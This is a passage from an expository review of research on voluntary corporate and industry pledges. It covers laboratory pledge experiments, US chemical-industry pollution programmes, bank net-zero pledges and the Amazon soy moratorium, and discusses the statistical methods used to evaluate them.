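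Fines for exceeding the limit raised compliance to 98 percent but did not reduce production, because players could avoid the fine by pledging little or not joining. In another version, players rated one another, and the best-rated member of each group had a tree planted in their name. This did not reduce production either, and it may have made pledges less ambitious. A company that expects outsiders to check its interim targets likewise has a reason to choose easy ones.

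Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, got a much better result by letting reviewers block pledges. Their players worked in pairs, and the computer carried out the pledges only if both players approved them. Otherwise, the common project did not go ahead. In the simplest version, if one player pledged all 12 of their units and the other only six, the generous player would lose just 1.5 units by refusing, while the other would lose 7.5 and so had a strong reason to avoid a refusal. The pairs did better with this rule than without it, and in the simplest version the gain lasted for all 20 rounds. But nobody in this game could break an approved pledge, which made it closer to a binding contract than to most industry pledges.

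Unenforced pledges can still help when players mainly need to coordinate. Carlsson, Ek and Lange found in *One bad apple spoils the barrel* that non-binding pledges improved a group's chances of reaching an uncertain threshold. The pledges helped most in a "weakest link" game, where the result depends on the lowest contribution. A player in that game gains little by paying less than the others, so has little reason to lie about what they will pay. An industry is in this position if a single accident at its worst company would discredit every company in it, though the worst company may still find the pledged work too expensive.

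### Intermediate steps

Freytag, Güth and colleagues (2014), in *Is regulation by milestones efficiency enhancing?*, added intermediate contribution targets to a game in which payments accumulate towards a final threshold. A group may lose everything if it misses the final target, or earlier if it misses an intermediate one. Few voluntary pledges have such automatic consequences. In the join-or-deliver model, the milestones correspond to checks with a high chance of detection and a large loss.

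The two rounds of contributions in Barrett and Dannenberg's game are closer to a milestone without a penalty, since everyone could see halfway through who was behind. Across the eleven groups that ended with at least 75 chips, only one player had contributed five chips or fewer in the first round. The six groups that ended with 50 or fewer had an average of 1.7 such players each. When the others saw how little these players had contributed, they reduced their own second contributions. Checking an interim target can therefore do harm if it exposes free riders and the other members can respond only by giving up too.

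Pledge organisers might set interim targets higher than necessary because they expect members to fall short. In *Facing Inflated Rules*, Grund and Monschau (2025) found that players in a threshold game were less likely to obey a rule that required more than the group needed. Some obeyed it anyway, so groups were less efficient at providing exactly the amount needed.

### Whether observers punish a broken pledge

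A company has more to fear from missing a target if customers, voters or investors care about it. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested how Americans react to a government's broken promise. In 2018 they asked 2,884 adults to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and promised to cut its carbon emissions by 25 percent. Respondents then read, at random, that the government had passed no new laws, laws to cut emissions by 5 percent, or laws to cut them by the full 25 percent. Half also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

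| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut of 5 percent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut of 25 percent | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, a government that delivered a fifth of its promise won most of the approval it would have received for keeping it in full. The respondents knew both the promise and the result, so a lack of information does not explain their leniency. Criticism made them much less lenient. If other countries criticised the government only when it broke its promise, full compliance would gain it about 30 points more approval than partial compliance, compared with nine points more without criticism. Publishing the results of an interim target may therefore achieve little unless someone also objects to them in public.

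When the government apologised, admitting that its critics were right and promising to do more, a 5 percent cut lowered its approval by eight points instead of 22. Defying the critics did little to change opinion. A company that misses a target, apologises and sets a new one might hope for similar forgiveness, but Tingley and Tomz point out that the public may not accept the excuse for long if nothing changes.

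The promise itself can also affect opinion. Tingley (2019), in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, describes earlier survey experiments in which Americans were much more supportive of policies to control emissions in scenarios where their government had joined the Paris Agreement. This fits the view that people who want action can cite aspirational talk to support their case. In a survey, however, respondents can support a policy without giving anything up.

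### When nobody can see the result

In the review experiments, the computer showed players what everyone had actually paid or produced. This verification was perfect and free, whereas unverified interim targets have none. The closest equivalent to such a target is the version of Barrett and Dannenberg's game in which players graded one another after pledging but before paying, so they could judge only the pledges. In that version, pledging three more chips improved a player's grade by about one full grade. When players gave grades after the final payment instead, pledging three more chips without paying them made the grade about half a grade worse.

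Koch's dissertation also includes an experiment on charitable giving. In one version, spectators could see how many charities a donor supported but not the total amount donated. Koch titles the discussion of the spectators' responses "Bluffing Works". A company that publishes a long list of safety or climate initiatives without their budgets gives readers similar information.

Some people keep promises that nobody enforces. In a field experiment with German students, reported in *Promises on the go*, 63 percent kept a promise to pay back at least half of €4, although they could foresee no harm to their reputation or other penalty for breaking it. In a control group that chose whether to pay without having promised, only 22 percent paid money back. The join-or-deliver model would predict no difference, because it leaves out the discomfort of breaking one's word. It is harder to say whether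 this discomfort influences companies' decisions, because the students had made the promise themselves, while a plant manager may have to deliver what a chief executive promised before leaving.

### From students to companies

These experiments give good evidence of cause and effect because the groups differed only in their rules. The researchers also knew the payoffs, so they could calculate exactly how far each group fell short of its best possible outcome.

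The experiments may understate what review can do, because companies face pressures that student players do not. A bad grade from an anonymous player is much less serious than losing a large customer or attracting more visits from a regulator. A company also has employees who may believe in the pledge and push for it from inside. But real pledges are harder to judge. Barrett and Dannenberg note that countries expressed their Paris pledges in different terms, which made their sacrifices hard to compare, while the players in their experiment all pledged chips.

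The largest difference between the experiment and industry pledges may be time. Participants in Del Ponte and colleagues' study made their promises and learned the results in about half an hour. A company that sets a target for 2035 has years in which its managers, its costs and the public's attention can change.

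## Members and non-members of pollution programmes compared

Researchers can follow companies for years after a pledge largely because American law requires factories to report their toxic releases to a public inventory. Since 1987 the inventory has covered both members and non-members of voluntary programmes, so researchers can compare the two groups without relying on what members choose to announce.

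### How the comparisons work

In a hypothetical programme, future members cut their releases by 4 percent a year before it starts, while other companies cut theirs by 3 percent. Once it is running, members cut by 6 percent a year and the others by 7 percent. Economists would compare these changes using a method called difference in differences. Members sped up by two percentage points and the others by four, so the estimate is that membership slowed cuts by two points a year. The programme could still truthfully announce that its members were cutting releases 50 percent faster than before.

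The calculation cancels out lasting differences between the groups, but not changes that members were about to make anyway, for instance because they had already ordered new equipment when they signed. Researchers therefore look for an instrument, something that makes a company more likely to join but does not otherwise affect the pollution they are measuring.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, give the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, meeting a programme's standards becomes cheaper for the whole company. Dow is then more likely to join and bring in its Louisiana plant too, although the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly reduce that plant's pollution. If plants like the one in Louisiana are cleaner than others, membership is the likely reason. The argument fails if Dow's engineers apply what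 they learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant. Statistical tests can make this possibility less of a worry but can't rule it out.

### Responsible Care

Responsible Care was compulsory for members of the American chemical makers' association, but each company set its own targets for cutting pollution. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices. Every year, each company assessed its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

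King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry. By this measure, firms that were members of the programme in 1990 were dirtier than other firms. They were also larger and better known. Harrison expected programmes that offer only recognition to attract companies that had already cleaned up, but this programme attracted companies with poor records and reputations to repair.

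From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry. The difference was no longer statistically clear when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. That test can use evidence only from firms that joined or left after 1990, and there were few of them. Membership grew from 130 to 160 firms.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about two. The same comparison of individual plants is less unfavourable to members, whose plants' improvement sped up roughly half as much as that of other plants. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew attention to the companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care did reduce pollution, but mostly among non-members. Members may also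 have looked worse at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. The models account for at most 7 percent of the variation in improvement, so membership explains little of it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought these results hard to interpret because few firms had changed status and because King and Lenox had estimated plant size using each plant's own report of how its output had changed. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report this as 0.8, 8 or 80.

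Gamper-Rabindran and Finger re-examined the question using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Between 1990 and 2000, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year among members and 2.6 percent a year among non-members. But after allowing for each plant's size, branch of industry, neighbourhood and past pollution, and for the company's decision to join, they found no reduction on average that they could credit to membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants emitted 7 to 9 percent more per employee than they would have outside the programme, which would cancel more than a year of the average plant's progress. In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, they estimated the increase in toxicity-weighted pollution at 15.9 percent.

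An increase here is relative to similar plants outside the programme, so a member's emissions could still have been falling. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared their estimates with and without the correction for joining, and inferred that the companies that joined were mainly those that found it harder to cut pollution. This selection effect made the programme look less effective, as Keating had feared would happen with energy conservation schemes, but correcting for it still did not reveal a benefit.

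### The 33/50 programme

Unlike Responsible Care, the EPA's 33/50 programme had a numerical goal with dates. But even in Vidovic and Khanna's uncorrected figures, the result depends heavily on which firms are compared.

| Who was compared | Cut by participants, 1991–1995 | Cut by the others |
|---|---|---|
| Stock-market-listed companies in their sample | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All companies in the EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% |
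| Plants of the listed companies that joined | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| Plants of all the companies that joined | 52.3% | 39.5% |

Before any corrections, the gap between members and non-members ranges from about minus one point to 13 points. Harrison's 19-point gap covered the years from 1990, which includes a year of cuts before the programme had properly begun.

For their main analysis, Vidovic and Khanna used the plants of 197 listed companies that had all joined the programme. Of these plants, 126 had also made their own commitment to the EPA and 1,908 had not. This design avoids comparing members with companies that chose not to join, but it tests only whether a plant's own commitment made a difference. If joining led a company to clean up all its plants, the comparison would miss that effect, because plants without their own commitment would have improved as well.

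Vidovic and Khanna's results are less decisive than their conclusion that a plant's participation was not associated with lower emissions. In one of their three main models, which accounts for government inspections, participating plants emitted about 57 percent less than the others, a statistically significant difference. In another, the estimated reduction was about 43 percent, but the margin of error ran from a 75 percent reduction to a 29 percent increase. These results could easily have come from a programme that halved its members' emissions or from one that had no effect.

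Vidovic and Khanna also tried a larger sample of 8,583 plants, included regardless of whether their parent company had joined, and found no clear effect. An earlier plant-level study by Bi and Khanna found that participation reduced emissions. When Vidovic and Khanna applied that study's method to their own data, participation appeared to raise emissions slightly, though the evidence for this was weak.

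Other researchers are similarly divided. Zhang and Khanna list four studies that credit the programme with reductions and several that do not. Part of the dispute concerns the general fall in pollution during those years. According to Innes and Sam (2008), a 1999 study found significant reductions, but Vidovic and Khanna later argued that the effect disappeared once they accounted for changes affecting all companies in a given year. The EPA had begun publishing factories' toxic releases shortly before the programme started, and embarrassment over those figures may have led both members and non-members to cut their releases.

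Zhang and Khanna estimate that participants cut their emissions by an average of 43 percent in the full sample, and by 25 percent when they kept only the participants that joined in the first year. They also tested whether large and small emitters responded differently, as their scrutiny model predicts. Among first-year participants, joining reduced emissions by 55 percent for those above a certain level of emissions and raised them by 113 percent for those below it. If this is right, two competent studies could reach opposite conclusions because their samples contained different proportions of large and small emitters.

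There is firmer evidence that the programme changed plants' practices. McGuire and colleagues studied about 12,000 plants. They used the EPA's early invitations to the 600 highest-emitting companies as an instrument for participation and controlled for each parent company's 1990 emissions. During the programme, participation made a plant 9 to 35 percent more likely to adopt various methods of reducing pollution. Some plants changed their processes to produce less waste, for example by replacing a toxic solvent. Others recycled their waste, burned it for energy or treated it. The effect was strongest for treatment, which the EPA considered the least desirable method. This is substantive action, since treatment equipment costs money, but the data record only whether a plant used a method, not how much pollution the programme prevented.

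### WasteWise

WasteWise, which the EPA started in 1994 to reduce ordinary solid waste, is closer to a pledge with unverified interim targets. Each member chooses its own goals and is supposed to report its progress to the EPA each year. Joining is free, and members can advertise their membership whether or not they report. According to *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs* (Delmas and Keller, 2005), only about 150 members, or roughly a fifth, sent in results in 1999. At the time of the study, the EPA had not dropped anyone for failing to report.

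Delmas and Keller compared members with one another, not with outsiders, to find out which ones reported. They sent a questionnaire to all 947 members in December 1999 and January 2000 and received 106 replies. Organisations that had joined to improve their relations with the EPA or to learn about waste reduction were more likely to report, as were those whose chief executive supported the programme. Those that had joined because membership was free were less likely to report. The EPA knew who had reported, but a member's neighbours and customers had little way of finding out, and wanting to impress them made no clear difference to reporting. The join-or-deliver model would predict this, since a member risks little with an audience that can't see whether it has kept its word.

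The survey has a serious weakness as a study of free riding. About 60 percent of the organisations that replied were reporting to the EPA, three times the share in the whole programme, so the survey mostly missed the free riders.

Delmas and Keller also conclude that late joiners are more likely to free-ride, because they have seen that nobody enforces the rules. But among later joiners, only those from 1999 reported significantly less than the founding members of 1994. They had belonged for less than a year when the survey began, and some may not yet have had a year's progress to report.

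Some members could have cut their waste without reporting it, and others could have exaggerated in their reports. Because so few members reported, the EPA could not have known whether most were meeting their goals.

### Why the results conflict

The way releases are measured can reverse a result. King and Lenox weighted chemicals by the size of spill that triggers emergency reporting, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Suppose a plant releases 1,000 pounds of the alcohol and 10 pounds of arsenic. If it halves the alcohol but lets the arsenic rise to 12 pounds, its total releases fall by 49 percent while its toxicity-weighted releases rise by 19 percent. The official 33/50 goal was measured in pounds, so this plant would have helped the EPA meet it if both chemicals had been on the list.

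The choice of weights has mattered less in practice than this example might suggest. King and Lenox tried a toxicity scale from Purdue University that agreed only loosely with theirs, and reached the same findings. Vidovic and Khanna's results also stayed much the same when they weighted releases by toxicity.

A bigger problem may be that a programme's effect on non-members hides part of what it achieved. Correcting for who joins doesn't solve this. Besides the effect of pressure, members of 33/50 could share what they learned about cleaner technology, and Zhang and Khanna cite several researchers who think this is why some studies find no effect.

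Programmes also change their rules. Responsible Care had no outside certification before 2002, and made it compulsory in 2005. King and Lenox's data end in 1996 and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's in 2001, so neither study shows how the programme worked with outside auditors. A study that combined the years before and after the change would have treated two different programmes as one.

### Two attempts to combine the evidence

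In 2008, Darnall and Sides pooled the results of nine earlier studies covering more than 30,000 firms. EPOnline's *Study* reported that companies outside voluntary programmes performed 7.7 percent better than participants, and 24 percent better than participants in programmes where companies monitored themselves. Darnall blamed the lack of outside oversight, but also suggested that non-participants might have had stronger goals.

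Darnall and Sides's percentages combine pollution with other measures, such as how much a company recycled and how long it spent in breach of the law. Pooling the studies also can't remove a flaw they share. If dirtier companies tend to join, nine studies that don't correct for this will produce similar but misleading results.

*When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024) draws on 103 studies of 23 programmes and compares the programmes by governance quality, meaning the rigour of their internal rules and institutions. It finds that participants' environmental and financial performance both improve more where governance is stronger, which supports club theory.

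But however many studies there are, they compare only 23 sets of rules, and programmes with strict rules probably differ in other ways too. For example, they may attract more committed companies or operate in countries where regulators are more demanding. A better test is to watch what happens when a single programme becomes stricter.

### What happened when auditors arrived

When Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory, researchers could test whether certification reduced emissions. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members' plants with others before and after the change. They corrected for companies' choice to join and tried models with different assumptions. On average, they found no statistically discernible effect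 of certification on emissions.

The findings on accidents are similar. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found that compulsory certification had no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

These results suggest that an outside audit is not enough to turn a weak pledge into a strong one. This is less surprising given that Responsible Care asked companies for management systems rather than results, so auditors had no emissions target to check them against.

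The studies may also have missed a real effect. Some members probably began preparing for certification before 2005, which would make the years before and after the deadline look more alike.

King and Lenox cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, as a case in which outside scrutiny may have worked. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice showed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The auditors were industry insiders, but they had the backing of a government agency that could close a plant. Rees's case study covers one unusual industry, with few companies and little competition between them, and it doesn't measure how much of the success came from the threat of closure.

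### Dated targets without public data

Of the three programmes, only 33/50 had a common interim target, for 1992. The comparisons estimate the effect of joining, not the separate effect of the interim target, so they can't show whether members would have done less with only the 1995 goal.

Some signs suggest that effort slackened after the final deadline. McGuire and colleagues cite a study by Bi and Khanna that found no effect on emissions in the two years after the programme ended. In their own data, participants' efforts to produce less of the targeted waste in the first place fell off immediately afterwards, while treatment and similar methods remained more common than at other plants. Perhaps companies kept using equipment they had already bought but stopped looking for new ways to avoid waste.

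Because of the public inventory, even 33/50 was not entirely unverified. The same inventory exposed the members of Responsible Care, who had set their own targets, to outside scrutiny. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Companies in those industries are much less likely to be caught missing a target than American chemical makers were in the 1990s, so 33/50 and Responsible Care may well have a better record than pledges nobody can check.

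## Bank climate pledges and the Amazon soy pledge, tested on outside data

The studies of American chemical plants relied on a public inventory of figures supplied by the plants themselves. Two other pledges can be checked against records that do not depend on the signatories' own accounts of their progress. The European Central Bank holds details of nearly all business loans in the euro area, and satellites show where farmers have cleared forest in the Amazon. The loan records show no clear change in lending as a result of the banks' pledge, while the satellite images suggest that the soy traders' pledge saved a large area of forest.

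### What the banks promised

Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which formed in 2021 and closed in 2025, promised to bring their financed emissions to net zero by 2050. A bank's financed emissions are those of the companies it lends to or invests in. Within 18 months of joining, each bank had to set targets for 2030 or sooner, starting with the sectors where it could make the most difference. Deutsche Bank, for example, chose oil and gas, power generation, transport and steel.

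The alliance gave members four years to have an outside body approve their targets. This approval did not show whether a bank had met its targets, and the banks reported their own progress. A bank could lose its membership for not reporting, but *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) found it unclear whether a bank would face any penalty for missing its targets. Verner says in MIT Sloan's *Banks' climate pledges don't add up to change, research finds* that banks "can almost write their own report cards".

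### Comparing the same loans at different banks

Sastry and colleagues studied 331 banking groups, 34 of which had joined the alliance. Members averaged €446 billion in assets, compared with about €30 billion for the others, and accounted for over 60 percent of bank lending in Europe. In 2018, before the alliance existed, mining (including coal, oil and gas) made up 1.39 percent of members' worldwide lending and 0.47 percent of other banks'. As with Responsible Care, the companies that joined had more to improve than those that didn't.

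The credit registry records the borrower, amount and interest rate for a bank's loans to any euro-area company that owes it more than €25,000. But less than a quarter of these banks' mining loans go to euro-area companies, so Sastry and colleagues also used the figures on worldwide lending by sector that the banks report to their supervisors.

Their method, called triple differences, adds one more comparison to difference in differences. They calculated how much a member's lending to its targeted sectors changed after it joined, compared with its lending to other sectors. They then subtracted the same figure for banks that had not joined:

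effect of joining = (change in targeted sectors − change in other sectors) at members − (the same difference at non-members)

Suppose members cut lending to power companies by 10 percent and increased other lending by 2 percent, a difference of −12 percentage points. If non-members cut lending to power companies by 7 percent and increased other lending by 5 percent, their difference is also −12, so the estimated effect of the pledge is zero. The calculation removes changes that affect a whole sector, such as a fall in power companies' demand for loans, and changes that affect all of a bank's lending, such as a shortage of capital.

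In their strictest analysis, Sastry and colleagues compared what different banks lent to the same company in the same year, using only companies that borrowed from at least two banks. This addresses the possibility that members' customers wanted to borrow less. The table gives their estimates, converted to percentages, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the bank joining | Range |
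|---|---|---|
| Lending to existing borrowers in targeted sectors | +1% | −3% to +5% |
| Worldwide lending to mining | +17% | −4% to +43% |
| Lending to existing borrowers in sectors the EU classes as green | 0% | −2% to +2% |
| Project finance for renewable power | +9% | −27% to +62% |
| Verified emissions of borrowers | −1% | −7% to +6% |

Members did not raise interest rates for companies in targeted sectors either. The data rule out an increase of more than 0.05 percentage points, on loans with interest rates of about 3 percent. Members were also about three percentage points more likely than other banks to start lending to new customers in those sectors, the opposite of what one would expect from a bank trying to leave them.

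Sastry and colleagues say that their estimates "rule out even moderate-sized effects", which is true of lending to targeted sectors, where a cut of even 5 percent would have shown up, but not of lending for renewable power. They identified renewable loans by searching project names for words such as "solar" and "wind" in several languages, and had usable figures for only about 100 banks. Their result is compatible with members having cut renewable lending by a quarter or raised it by half.

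### Whether banks changed their borrowers

A bank could also keep lending to a polluting company and press it to clean up. Many banks say they prefer this, since the world will still need steel and transport. Sastry and colleagues looked for signs of this pressure and found that companies were no more likely to adopt a formal climate target after their main lender joined the alliance. But fewer than 200 of roughly 1.4 million borrowers had such a target by 2023. Most of the others were probably too small to consider one, so an average across all borrowers is weak evidence of how banks treat the largest polluters they lend to.

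The emissions figures are a better test. The European Union's carbon market requires companies in heavy industry and power generation to monitor their emissions and buy allowances to cover them. Sastry and colleagues matched 844 of these companies to their lenders. Emissions fell by about 1 percent more when a company's main lender had joined the climate pledge, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

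However, 27 of the 34 banks joined in 2021, and the data end in 2023. A steelmaker that borrowed in 2022 to replace a blast furnace would still have been running the old one in 2023. Morse and Sastry (2024) acknowledge in *The Economics of Net Zero Banking* that such lending may look the same as greenwashing in the short run. Angelico and Bernardini (2025) also studied euro-area banks in *Banks' carbon pledges*. They found that pledges had weak and varied effects on lending to carbon-intensive sectors, and that these effects appeared only after a few years. The evidence therefore shows that the banks had made little visible progress by 2023, but not that they would have missed their 2030 targets.

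### A 20 percent cut that other banks matched

The first version of the study seems to have reached a different result. Sastry and colleagues reported in that version that members cut lending to their targeted sectors by about 20 percent after joining, or by 13 percent relative to the same banks' lending to other sectors. The later version left out these figures and reported no cut in the supply of credit.

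The two versions agree, because the 20 percent figure compares members only with their own past. The first version also found no effect once it took other banks into account. Lending to these sectors had fallen similarly at banks that had made no pledge, so members would probably have made the cut anyway. The later version added another year of data and the tests of renewable finance and verified emissions.

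Sastry and colleagues point out that the 20 percent is the figure a bank would give in its own progress report. A member could have reported it truthfully, and an auditor could have confirmed it, even if the same change would have happened without the pledge.

Non-members are not always a good guide to what members would have done without joining. Rachedi (2025), in conference slides also titled *Business as Usual*, notes that members were far larger than other banks and that many events after 2018, especially in 2020, affected large and small banks differently. The method works only if those events did not change large banks' preference for one sector over another. Rachedi suggests looking for an instrumental variable, such as how much a bank's directors care about the environment.

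Rachedi also asks whether all banks were reducing the carbon in their loans over the same period, with members just more public about it. If banks were responding to falling demand or pressure from supervisors, the pledge still had no effect. But if the alliance had changed what investors expected of every large bank, comparing members with non-members would miss some of its effect, as may have happened with Responsible Care.

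### What the banks gained

After banks joined, their ratings from MSCI, which grades firms on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, rose by more than half a notch on average. A full notch is the step from AA to AAA. Their environmental scores rose by 0.77 on a ten-point scale. Sastry and colleagues consider this a real benefit because higher ratings can attract institutional investors.

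This estimate compares members only with their own past, so it has the same weakness as the estimate of a 20 percent cut in lending. If MSCI was raising its ratings of all large banks in those years, joining may have raised a member's rating by less than half a notch.

Taken at face value, the result is a good example of the join-or-deliver model when outsiders are unlikely to catch a broken promise. Members improved their reputations without having to change their lending. Rachedi asks why, then, not every bank joined. One possible answer is that members need staff to set targets and write reports, and a small bank has little to gain from joining if MSCI does not rate it and few institutional investors consider buying its shares.

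### An earlier pledge that did affect lending

Kacperczyk and Peydró (2024), in *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, reach a different conclusion about an earlier group of banks. They studied 27 banks that signed up from 2015 onwards to the Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate targets. Their sample also included 2,216 companies that take out syndicated loans, which several banks provide together. To separate the effect of a bank's pledge from its choice of customers, they counted a company as connected to a bank only if it had borrowed from that bank between 2000 and 2012.

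After their banks signed climate pledges, companies with high emissions had less debt than similar companies whose banks had not signed. A company with emissions one standard deviation above average, here more than ten times as high, had 5.5 percent less total debt and 10.4 percent less bank debt. The banks mostly stayed out of new loans to these companies instead of lending smaller amounts. When Kacperczyk and Peydró compared banks lending to the same company at the same time, those that had signed were less likely to take part in a loan if the company's emissions were high.

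The borrowing companies cut their investment and shrank, but their emissions did not fall. Their environmental scores from MSCI improved, mainly because they disclosed and communicated more. Kacperczyk and Peydró read this as evidence of greenwashing by the companies. The banks apparently did not trust the improved scores, since they kept reducing their loans. So the pledge led the banks to take real action on lending but had no measurable effect on the emissions it was supposed to reduce.

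The two studies may disagree about lending for several reasons:

- **The banks' motives.** Kacperczyk and Peydró argue that banks that signed early, before climate pledges were normal in the industry, were more likely to mean it.
- **The kind of loan.** Syndicated loans go mostly to large companies and make up less than 15 percent of the lending in Sastry and colleagues' data. A bank might drop a few famous polluters and leave the rest of its lending alone.
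- **The definition of a polluter.** Kacperczyk and Peydró used each company's own emissions, while Sastry and colleagues mostly used its sector. A bank that moved its money from a dirty power company to a cleaner one would look greener in one study and unchanged in the other. But emissions data for individual companies are often voluntary or estimated, and Sastry and colleagues warn that results in this field depend heavily on such choices.

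Another explanation is that the two studies share some banks. BBVA, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole, ING and Société Générale were early signatories and also joined the alliance in 2021. Sastry and colleagues' loan data begin in 2018. If these five banks had already dropped the borrowers they were willing to lose, a second pledge would have changed little, and both studies could be right. Removing the early signatories from the later sample would test this.

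Kacperczyk and Peydró's results also have limits. More than 80 percent of their companies had some connection to a bank that signed, which leaves a small comparison group. The first signatures also came in 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement and a slump in oil prices, although the findings held with oil and gas companies excluded.

When a bank does cut its lending, the borrower may simply borrow elsewhere. The Invading Sea (2025), an environmental news site, reports that when European banks sharply cut fossil fuel funding, other banks and private lenders replaced them. In Kacperczyk and Peydró's data, however, borrowers replaced only part of the lost credit.

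Banks can change their lending quickly when a law gives them a financial reason. *Banking on Carbon* (Ivanov, Kruttli and Watugala, 2024) found that banks soon gave high emitters facing a carbon-pricing law shorter loans at higher interest rates, at least when the companies were privately owned. So it is unlikely that banks responded slowly to the alliance because they could not change their lending.

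### The soy moratorium

In 2006 Greenpeace published an investigation linking soy from cleared rainforest to European meat and fast food. Within months the two associations of Brazil's soy traders, whose members bought about 90 percent of the region's soy, announced that those members would not buy soy grown on Amazon land cleared after July 2006. In 2014 the associations moved the cut-off date to July 2008 to match Brazil's new forest law.

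Under the pledge, known as the soy moratorium, every purchase from the first harvest onwards either complied or did not, so there was no distant goal that needed interim targets. A working group of traders and environmental organisations, which the government later joined, compared satellite images of recent clearing with images of soy fields. Traders then refused to buy from farms that grew soy on recently cleared land, and auditors checked the traders' purchases.

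*Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs et al., 2015) used satellite data to find out what new soy fields had replaced. In the two years before the moratorium, nearly 30 percent of soy expansion in the Amazon came from clearing forest. By 2014 the figure was about 1 percent, although farmers had planted another 1.3 million hectares of soy, mostly on land that was already clear, such as old cattle pasture.

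This fall doesn't by itself prove that the moratorium worked, since Brazil also strengthened enforcement against illegal clearing in those years, and deforestation in the Amazon fell for other reasons too. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr et al., 2020) tries to isolate the pledge's share. Like the main bank study, it uses triple differences, comparing land suitable for soy with unsuitable land, before and after 2006, in the Amazon and in the neighbouring Cerrado, a savanna region the moratorium did not cover. A general crackdown in the Amazon should have protected both kinds of land, while the moratorium should mainly have protected land suitable for soy.

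The Amazon soy moratorium lowered the rate of deforestation on soy-suitable land by an estimated 0.66 percentage points (±0.32). That amounts to about 18,000 square kilometres of forest saved over the first decade (±9,000). Even the low end of that range is several times the area of Greater London.

### Leakage to other land

The moratorium left several ways for leakage to occur, meaning that the pledge could move damage instead of preventing it. It covered only fields planted with soy, so a farmer could clear forest for cattle on another part of the same farm and still sell soy to the traders. It also applied only in the Amazon. In the neighboring Cerrado, Gibbs and colleagues found that between 11 and 23 percent of each year's soy expansion from 2007 to 2013 replaced native vegetation.

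Those figures alone do not prove leakage, because farmers were clearing the Cerrado before the moratorium. But if the moratorium pushed some farmers there, Heilmayr and colleagues' method would overstate the moratorium's success, since extra clearing in the comparison region makes the Amazon look better.

Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation in Brazil*, used an economic model to estimate how much clearing such policies move elsewhere. They put leakage within Brazil at 43 to 50 percent of the forest saved, and leakage to other countries at less than 3 percent. If leakage offset half of the 18,000 square kilometres, the moratorium would still have saved about 9,000. The model also covers proposed policies, so the estimate is only a rough guide to the moratorium's own effect.

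### The traders leave

Many Brazilian farmers resented the moratorium because it penalised clearing that the law allowed. In August 2025 the investigative branch of CADE, Brazil's competition authority, ordered the traders to suspend it while the authority examined whether they were acting as a buyers' cartel. CADE's tribunal later postponed the suspension until January 2026.

By then the traders faced a more direct cost. Mato Grosso, the state that grows the most soy, had passed a law withdrawing tax benefits from companies that follow private environmental agreements stricter than Brazilian law. The law took effect at the start of 2026, and that January the main traders' association, ABIOVE, whose members include Cargill and Bunge, announced it was leaving the moratorium.

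### Why the soy pledge did better

The moratorium and the banking alliance differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. Evidence from within Brazil helps assess how much some of these differences mattered.

Brazilian law may have helped, since it requires landowners in the Amazon forest to keep native vegetation on 80 percent of their property. But Gibbs and colleagues found at least 627 soy farms in Mato Grosso that had cleared forest illegally during the moratorium, while the traders had excluded only 115 farms for breaking the moratorium's rules. Many of the farmers who broke the law did not plant soy on the land they cleared, and so kept their buyers. This suggests that farmers took losing their buyers more seriously than breaking the law. Heilmayr and colleagues conclude that the moratorium's success still depended on public registers of land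 ownership and on the government's monitoring of deforestation. Traders needed the registers to identify whose soy to refuse when satellite images showed cleared land.

Monitoring and exclusion are harder to separate, because the soy moratorium used monitoring to carry out exclusion. The banks' case shows only that the existence of good data is not enough. The European Central Bank had loan-by-loan records throughout, but it collected them for other purposes and kept them confidential, so customers and campaigners could not use them to check a bank's promise. Nobody knows whether making the records public, without any penalty, would have changed the banks' behavior.

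The small number of buyers mattered because a farmer the traders refused had few other places to sell. The alliance's members also controlled most of their market, with over 60 percent of European bank lending, but a company can borrow from a bank outside the alliance or sell bonds. Since the traders' market share also made exclusion a serious threat, the comparison can't separate these two explanations either.

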